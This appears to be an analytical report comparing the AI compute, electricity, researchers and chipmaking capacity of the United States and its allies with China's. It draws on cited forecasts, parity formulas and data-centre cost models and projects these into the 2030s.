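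The United States can use a larger share of Canada's researchers than Canada can use of America's, because American laboratories offer higher salaries and more compute. This makes it easier for a company in San Francisco to hire from Toronto than the reverse.

Governments can lower such barriers, but it takes time even among close allies. Australia, Britain and the United States announced their AUKUS defence pact in September 2021. To work well, the pact needed an exemption from many American licensing rules on defence technology. The exemption took effect three years after the announcement.

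Money crosses allied borders more easily than people do, but investors put it where they expect better returns. In the financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a 100-megawatt American data centre is worth about $10 billion over its life. A year's delay reduces that by $543 million, while losing typical state tax incentives reduces it by $338 million. If German costs and revenues were similar, Germany would have to offer incentives worth about 1.6 times those of a typical American state to make up for one extra year of delay.

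Allied governments also screen each other's investments. In early 2022 a €4.35 billion offer by GlobalWafers of Taiwan for Siltronic, a German maker of silicon wafers, lapsed because the German government had not finished its review by the deadline. GlobalWafers later built a wafer plant in Texas, so the money stayed within the allied group, but Taiwan and Germany lost the chance to combine two companies that make a scarce input.

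### How much sharing would be enough

To match China's electricity generation, the United States would need to be able to use 98% of what the other countries on the allied list generate:

(10,578 − 4,520) ÷ 6,164 = 0.98

Adding India lowers the requirement to 73%, and using the wide list lowers it to about 67%.

None of these shares is plausible. Canada is the only country on the allied list with power lines to the United States, and its exports in recent years have been a few tens of terawatt-hours. Even 50 TWh would be less than 1% of what the allies generate. American companies can use more allied electricity by putting data centres in allied countries. Data centres use about 7% of American electricity. If the allies set aside the same share of their own electricity for data centres open to American companies, it would come to about 430 TWh. A 7% share is still far below the break-even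 share, but 430 TWh is more than twice what all the AI chips in the United States would use at full load.

AI does not require matching China's total electricity generation, however. The United States generates less than half as much electricity as China, but its data centres used more in 2024. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Weakest Link* puts their use at 184 to 231 TWh, compared with about 140 TWh in China.

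For researchers, authorships at the 2025 NeurIPS conference give a break-even share of 70%. That calculation includes only the five allies with published figures. If France, Japan, Taiwan and the smaller EU countries add another 1,500 authorships, the requirement falls to

(12,046 − 9,058) ÷ (4,286 + 1,500) = 0.52

A share of one half is plausible for open research, since allied researchers already publish together and use each other's methods. But Chinese researchers can use those methods too. One half seems too high for secret work at the leading companies, because most researchers in Seoul or Berlin do not work for an American laboratory, and many would not want to move.

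The next table applies the discounted sum to three inputs. The 7% for electricity is the share that American data centres use, and the 50% for the other two is only an assumption. The researcher row includes the five allies with published figures.

| Input | Break-even usable share | Assumed usable share | Discounted allied total, with China at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute, by location | none needed | 50% | 770 |
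| NeurIPS authorships, by workplace | 70% | 50% | 93 |
| Electricity generated | 98% | 7% | 47 |

With full sharing, the group is ahead of China in compute, researchers and electricity. With these discounts, it stays far ahead in compute, falls slightly behind in researchers and has less than half of China's electricity. The discount hardly affects the compute result because the allies have so little compute, but it does affect the result for researchers, where a usable share of 80% would put the group ahead again.

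### Markets and duplicate factories

One counterargument is that markets already combine allied inputs without a treaty requiring it. Companies in several countries contribute to an Nvidia chip because each earns money from its part. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* goes further and places TSMC within the American sphere of influence, because the company depends on equipment from the United States and its allies.

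For chip production this reply is largely right. The usable share of Taiwan's factories is close to 1 for an American company that has booked capacity. But sellers supply whoever pays, which is also why Tencent could rent chips in Japan. Governments may also override the market when goods are scarce. In March 2021 Italy blocked the export of 250,000 Covid vaccine doses to Australia, although the countries were on good terms and the manufacturer had agreed to supply the doses. Estimates of the usable share that are based on normal trade may therefore be too high for a crisis.

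Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that markets alone are unlikely to be enough, even in normal times. Chinese companies have a protected home market and enormous production capacity, which let them cut costs. Rhodium says only a coalition can match that scale, and proposes shared standards for trusted networks. These would reserve parts of the market outside China for allied companies, giving them enough customers to justify investment. The proposal implies that allies have not yet pooled their demand, even where they have pooled supply.

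Another reply is that unpooled inputs provide insurance. Suppose one factory can make 100 units a year and has a 5% chance of being shut all year. Two smaller factories that can make 45 units each, and each have an independent 5% chance of being shut, would make at most 90 units, but the chance of losing all output would fall to 0.25%.

| | Expected output | Chance of no output |
|---|---|---|
| One factory making 100 | 95 | 5% |
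| Two factories making 45 each | 85.5 | 0.25% |

TSMC's plants in Arizona and Japan provide some of this insurance, though less than the example suggests, because they still rely on engineers and suppliers in Taiwan.

Having several competing AI companies also limits the damage when one has a setback. When Anthropic withdrew its two models in June, its customers could still use OpenAI's. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release later delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, according to Parrack, but they did not stop work at other companies. If one laboratory had held all American compute, either company's problems would have done much more damage.

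### Whether China can pool its own

The comparison so far discounts the allies' inputs but counts China's in full, which is too generous to China. China has one government, but its AI companies compete fiercely, as *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) describes, and its provinces compete for investment. If China could use only 90% of its researchers' work for a common purpose, the break-even share for the five allies would fall from 70% to 42%. The same objection applies to the American total, since Google does not share its best unpublished ideas with OpenAI.

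In 2022 Beijing launched the National Unified Computing Power Network to pool compute by connecting data centres across the country, much as a grid connects power stations. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* reports a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025, with 60% of it in designated hub regions. That equals 300,000 H100s if the target refers to operations on 16-bit numbers. CSIS instead credits each H100 with 4 petaflops, which the chip reaches only with shorter numbers and favourable data, so its method gives just 75,000. Either way, the network would cover at most about a sixth of the compute that ChinaTalk estimates is inside China.

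Some Chinese capacity has stood idle. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited reports from two Chinese news outlets that up to 80% of newly built computing resources were unused. Local governments and inexperienced investors had rushed to build data centres, often in places or with equipment that AI developers did not want. The figure is old and may never have described the whole country. But Chinese companies have since rented about a million H100-equivalents abroad, which they would be unlikely to do if good chips were available at home. The idle capacity was therefore probably unsuitable for training a leading model, and connecting it to a network would not make it suitable.

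The network also cannot easily reach all the compute that Chinese companies use. Some of it is abroad, and buyers of smuggled chips have reason to keep them off any public register. Without the overseas compute and smuggled chips, ChinaTalk's total falls by more than half, to 1.36 million H100-equivalents, which is less than OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. The Chinese chips also come from more than ten designers, and developers cannot easily combine different makes in one training run.

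CSIS nevertheless argues that national totals are the wrong measure, because China needs only enough concentrated compute for one laboratory to match the Americans. It judged that China could already build a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size used in the largest American training runs at the time, and could build much larger ones. There is little sign of such concentration so far. Huawei's site at Horinger has 7% of the capacity of the largest American one. But CSIS expected China to hide its large clusters, for instance in former industrial sites, so the lack of a known one doesn't prove that none exists.

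Parrack lists a similar objection to his own case for slowing AI research: China might pool its compute when America cannot. His figures show why this matters. Since the American lead is larger between the countries (9 to 1) than between leading laboratories (3.5 to 1), the leading Chinese laboratory must already have a larger share of its country's compute:

9 ÷ 3.5 = 2.6 times the American laboratory's share

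Suppose the leading Chinese laboratory has 30% of China's compute. If it received the rest, its compute would increase 3.3-fold, and the American laboratory would go from having 3.5 times as much compute to having 1.05 times as much.

Pooling would not give China any more chips, however, so other Chinese companies would have to stop training models and serving customers. America would still have nine times as much compute as China in total, most of it outside that one laboratory. Washington could also respond by pooling. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders first, though using it to combine the chips of rival AI laboratories would be a much bigger step than using it to speed up an equipment order.

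## Projections to the 2030s

How long the American lead in computing power lasts depends less on its size today than on how fast each side adds chips. If the ratio between the two stocks is R, and China's stock grows g times as fast as America's each year, they are equal after

years to parity = ln R ÷ ln g

Suppose America's stock doubles every year and China's triples. Then g, China's annual growth factor divided by America's, is 1.5, and a lead of 8 to 1 lasts ln 8 ÷ ln 1.5, or about five years. A lead of 6 to 1 would last 4.4 years and one of 13 to 1 would last 6.3, so disagreement about the present ratio changes the catch-up date by only about two years. The date is much more sensitive to g. If g is 1.1, an 8 to 1 lead lasts 22 years, and if g is 1 or below, China never catches up.

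China's own chip production is currently too small to bring g above 1. If China has 12.5 units of compute and America has 100, America leads by 8 to 1. If America then adds 100 units in a year and China makes 4% as much, America will have 200 units and China 16.5, a lead of about 12 to 1. To hold the ratio at 8 to 1, China would have to get another 8.5 units from abroad, about twice what it makes itself.

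### Chinese chips and memory

In a 2026 report on Huawei's chip plans, Epoch AI bases its estimates on the supply of HBM, the part Huawei lacks most. It takes the number of wafers that Chinese memory makers will probably devote to HBM, estimates how many Huawei chips that memory could equip, and converts the chips to H100-equivalents. The wafer figures come from SemiAnalysis, which expects CXMT, China's largest memory maker, to increase its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month in 2028.

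Even with that twentyfold increase, Huawei would produce only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 if it used Chinese HBM alone. Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. The gap is the product of two smaller ones:

output gap = gap in usable memory × gap in computing speed per gigabyte of memory

2026: 73 × 2.7 = about 200

2028: 11 × 9 = about 100

In this forecast, China closes most of the memory gap, but the total gap only halves because Nvidia's newer chips do much more calculation per gigabyte. Measured by memory bandwidth, the total gap falls from 71 to 32.

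Huawei's actual output in 2026 is higher than the calculation implies, at just under 4% of Nvidia's, because Huawei also uses stockpiled, smuggled and slower memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Smuggling could replace some of it, but even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied to it in 2028, its output would reach only 11% of Nvidia's. In a deliberately optimistic case for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what Nvidia would make in 2028.

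Processors are probably not the main constraint on China's AI chip output. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecasts that SMIC will be able to start 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025, and that Huawei could make millions of dies a month from 20,000 of those wafers. But SMIC is slow. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes eight months from bare wafer to finished processor, compared with about three for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. CXMT is preparing a memory plant in Shanghai two to three times the size of its main one, with a target of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*. The plant would make ordinary memory as well as HBM, so its size is only a rough guide to AI chip output.

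A forecast from the broker Bernstein is much more optimistic. According to gotodistance, a defence forum user posting in *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, Bernstein expects Chinese companies to be able to supply $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than Chinese customers want to buy. This is compatible with Huawei making 1% of Nvidia's output, since a country can meet its own demand and still have far less compute than a rival, particularly if its chips cost more for the same speed. But TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* finds that the gap between Chinese demand and supply is still widening, so that trend would have to reverse sharply within two years for Bernstein's forecast to come true.

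### Factories in 2032

These forecasts compare companies, mostly Nvidia and Huawei. Nvidia's figure includes allied production without showing it separately, and the forecasts omit the chips that Google and Amazon design. The main projection for allied factories was made by Varadarajan and colleagues for SIA and BCG in 2024. They expected the American share of capacity below 10 nanometres to rise from about zero in 2022 to 28% in 2032, while Taiwan's fell from 69% to 47% and South Korea's from 31% to 9%. They expected China to have 2% in 2032.

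If these projections are right, the allied group will depend much less on Taiwan. The United States, South Korea, Europe and Japan would together have almost half of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity, up from 31% in 2022.

The 2% figure for China already looks too low. SMIC's forecast 80,000 wafers a month would be 2% of the total only if the world started 4 million advanced wafers a month, several times what it does now. China's share of capacity will probably be well above 2%, although a wafer count doesn't reflect that SMIC gets fewer working chips from each wafer than TSMC.

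### Computing power by region in 2031

Europe 2031 is unusual in dividing the world's future AI compute among regions. It measures data centres by their power, which it forecasts will grow from about 30 gigawatts at the beginning of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold as toolmakers fail to keep up with demand for EUV machines.

The total is based on an estimate that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031. If they were used only for AI chips, they could make enough from 2026 onwards for 780 to 870 gigawatts. Using half of their capacity for AI would give 390 to 430 gigawatts, slightly above the forecast. The next table also shows the calculated electricity use of each region's AI data centres at full load.

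| | Share of world AI compute, 2031 | Gigawatts | Electricity at full load (TWh a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | just under 70% | about 255 | about 2,230 |
| China | 15% | about 56 | about 490 |
| Europe | just over 5% | about 21 | about 180 |
| Rest of the world | 11% | about 41 | about 360 |

The United States would lead China by 4.6 to 1 in power capacity in 2031. Adding Europe and the 7.6 gigawatts that developers have announced in Canada and South Korea raises the allied lead to about 5.1 to 1. Both ratios understate the lead in computing power because China's chips do less computation per watt. China's share of capacity rises from about 11% to 15% over five years, so if America's share stays near 70%, China's capacity grows about 6% a year relative to America's. At that pace, China would take another 25 years after 2031 to reach parity with the United States.

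The American figure is the most doubtful. At full load, those data centres would use half as much electricity as the country generated in 2025. They would need roughly 2,000 TWh more than American AI uses now, but national demand would rise by only about 650 TWh in five years if it kept growing as it did in 2025. The Chinese data centres would need less electricity than the increase in China's demand in 2025 alone. In August 2025, Epoch AI and EPRI, an American electricity research institute, made a much lower forecast that American AI would need more than 50 gigawatts by 2030.

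Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the largest training run feasible by 2030 would take about 2 × 10²⁹ operations, with electricity as the tightest constraint. The study did not divide the resources among countries. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) argues that leading developers can still grow for a few years by taking a larger share of existing compute, but that further growth would require an economic transformation.

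| Forecast | Last year covered | Who it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire | 2027 | Nvidia and Huawei | Huawei makes 1 to 2% of Nvidia's output |
| Epoch AI | 2028, with a rough case for 2030 | Nvidia and Huawei | Huawei makes about 1% in 2028 with Chinese memory |
| Anthropic | 2028 | American and Chinese models | Chinese models are a few months or 12 to 24 months behind |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | United States, China, Europe, rest of the world | United States leads China by 4.6 to 1 |
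| Varadarajan and colleagues | 2032 | All main chipmaking countries | China has 2% of leading-edge capacity |

### Electricity and doctorates

China should pull ahead of the allied group in electricity generation. If annual generation in China, the United States, the EU and Japan rises each year by as much as demand grew there in 2025, and the other allies' generation stays level, China will generate about 13,100 TWh in 2030 and the group about 11,500 TWh. Adding India's 2025 output would put the group back in front. To do the same in 2035, India would have to generate about 3,300 TWh, which would require growth of almost 5% a year for ten years. Assuming steady yearly additions is crude, particularly for the United States, where data centres are already accelerating demand growth.

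The supply of researchers is somewhat easier to predict, because a student who starts a doctorate in 2026 will finish around 2031. CSET predicted in 2021 that Chinese universities would award more than 77,000 doctorates in science and engineering in 2025, compared with about 40,000 in the United States. If foreign students are left out of the American figure, the Chinese figure is more than three times as large. The forecast did not cover American allies or count AI doctorates separately. It is also of little help in estimating how many graduates will stay where they trained, or how much research people will still be doing in the 2030s.

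### Export controls and Anthropic's two scenarios

American policy explains much of the difference between forecasts. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would double the American lead in 2027, from 6:1 to 12:1. Doubling R adds ln 2 ÷ ln g years, which is 1.7 years if g is 1.5 and more than seven if g is 1.1.

Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 differ in how tightly the United States restricts China's access to AI technology. In the first, Washington stops chip smuggling, tightens controls on chipmaking tools, and prevents Chinese developers from using foreign data centres or training on the outputs of American models. American models are then 12 to 24 months ahead, and China doesn't match the 2028 releases until 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington leaves these gaps open or loosens its rules, and Chinese models trail by a few months. Chinese developers make up for the lag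 by selling cheaply and getting companies and the state to adopt AI faster.

China's chip industry stays weak in both scenarios, so the difference between them comes from China's access to American chips and models. Anthropic gives neither scenario a probability, and neither scenario projects allied inputs. Since the paper appeared in May 2026, the US government has restricted remote access to chips, which is one of the steps in the first scenario, but Congress has not passed the bill on chipmaking tools.

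### How fast each country can build

If America runs short of power, the chips it cannot use may go to allies that have data centres to house them. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues shows why companies care so much about speed. It calculates the value of a new 100-megawatt data centre over twelve years from its revenue, running costs, taxes, construction costs and final resale value. An American site is worth about $10 billion on these assumptions.

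| Change to a 100-megawatt American site | Loss of value ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Opening 18 months late | 877 |
| Opening a year late | 543 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | 441 |
| Opening six months late | 353 |
| No state tax incentives | 338 |
| 20% tariff on servers, with 60% passed on to the buyer | 172 |

At full capacity the site earns nearly $200 million a month. A year's delay costs less than the year's revenue of over $2 billion, because the owner postpones that revenue instead of losing it and can put off buying most of the chips. Doubling the electricity price matters less than a year's delay because power costs under 5% of revenue in the model. These results depend on high prices for computing time. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the site's value, more than any other location's advantage over the United States.

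The model's estimates of the time from project approval to first operation range from 22 months in the United Arab Emirates to 42 in Germany, with 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain and 40 in South Korea. These averages include sites that generate their own power at first, but exclude early planning and about a year of building up to full capacity. If fighting in the Gulf delayed projects by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs, the Emirates would drop from first to sixth among the ten countries.

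The electricity grid limits how long the United States can sustain its current pace. In 2024, new power stations waited a median of 30 months for approval and took another 35 months to reach commercial operation. A plant that applies today may therefore not run until 2032. Large transformers take more than two years to arrive, and sometimes five.

Local opposition may also slow construction. On 3 November 2026, American voters sided against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota (Capital B, *Revolting Against Data Centers*, 2026). Opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. When one town refuses a project, the developer mostly builds it elsewhere, and has good reason to move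 quickly because a six-month delay costs $353 million. National construction would slow more if whole states refused.

### Abilene and the European gigafactories

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, received its first Nvidia chips in June 2025. The first phase took 13 months to get power, and by December the site was running about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. That June, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in AI gigafactories, the large computing centres it wants to support.

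The Commission opened its formal call for AI gigafactories on 30 July 2026 and hoped to have them working by mid-2028 (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026). It offered up to €10 billion of public money and expected another €20 billion from private investors (Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November*, 2026). But no bids had arrived by late October, and the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December (Economía Digital, *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA*, 2026). On 5 November the EU's supercomputing body extended the deadline for one of the call's two lots again, to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, and kept the December date for the other (EuroHPC JU, 2026).

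Holland High Tech, a Dutch technology organisation, lists the minimum sizes of the European gigafactories as 75,000 AI chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones. Bids are due as late as February, and operators have up to 18 months after signing a contract to start running the sites, so opening by mid-2028 is now optimistic. A large site of the minimum size would open with as many chips as Abilene had in December 2025, though the chips would be newer.

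The seven sites together would hold at least 600,000 chips. If each chip were as fast as a B200, that would equal 1.5 million H100s, or 7.5% of the world's stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. If the world's stock doubles every year, their share would fall below 2% by mid-2028. Private projects matter more to Europe's total. Europe 2031 counts enough existing and announced sites to raise Europe's capacity from 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to almost 21 in 2031, with 37% of it in France. Some of those sites may never open.

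Faster building in Europe would add little to the allied total as long as chips are scarce. In an alternative scenario, Europe 2031 triples Europe's share to 15% without adding to the world's supply. About nine percentage points of the gain come from the United States and only 1.5 from China. The combined share of the United States and Europe would rise from 4.9 times China's to about 5.6 times, mainly because China's share falls. If American sites ran out of power before they ran out of chips, allied sites would add much more.

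### How earlier forecasts turned out

Forecasters underestimated how many chips Huawei would make in 2025. The American government expected 200,000, and the highest public estimate was 400,000, half of McGuire's deliberately generous figure of 800,000, which Epoch AI later settled on. Huawei reached that total largely by using foreign memory and processor dies that it had stockpiled or smuggled, so the total is better evidence about the enforcement of export controls than about the capacity of Chinese factories.

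McGuire also calculated that if Nvidia sold China 3 million H200 chips in 2026, they would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Nothing on that scale has happened. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company had "dropped to zero" in China. McGuire also expected Huawei to have no chip better than the H200 until the end of 2027, but Huawei has since sped up its schedule for the Ascend 960, which is now due sooner. An earlier design does not relieve the memory shortage, though.

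Forecasts of the world's total AI compute have fallen. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project forecast 435 gigawatts by 2030. Europe 2031, which builds on that work, forecasts about 370 a year later.

### Beyond 2031

No credible projection gives AI compute by country for the mid-2030s, and none gives an allied total for capital or AI researchers that far ahead. One reason is that nobody can say with confidence whether China will first make its own advanced lithography machines in 2031 or 2038. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to do so before 2030, which leaves SMIC with transistors about half as dense as TSMC's.

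Huawei has another plan, which is to stack two layers of processor circuits so that a chip holds more transistors without smaller ones. Its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030. The difficulty is defects, which ruin large dies far more often than small ones:

yield = e^(−defects per unit of area × area)

If 70% of phone processors measuring 137 square millimetres work, the same defect rate leaves only 12% of 800-square-millimetre AI dies working. If Huawei bonds two of these dies without testing them first, fewer than 2% of the pairs work, because both dies must work. With 400-square-millimetre dies, the size in Huawei's current chips, about 12% of pairs would work. Testing each die before bonding avoids much of the loss, and China can still import most of the bonding tools. However, Nvidia plans to stack denser circuits two years earlier.

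In the parity formula, small changes in these unknowns can move the date by decades. Suppose America leads by 4.6 to 1 in 2031 and its stock then grows by 25% a year. If China's grows by 30%, g is 1.04 and parity comes around 2070. If China's grows by 50%, g is 1.2 and parity comes around 2039.
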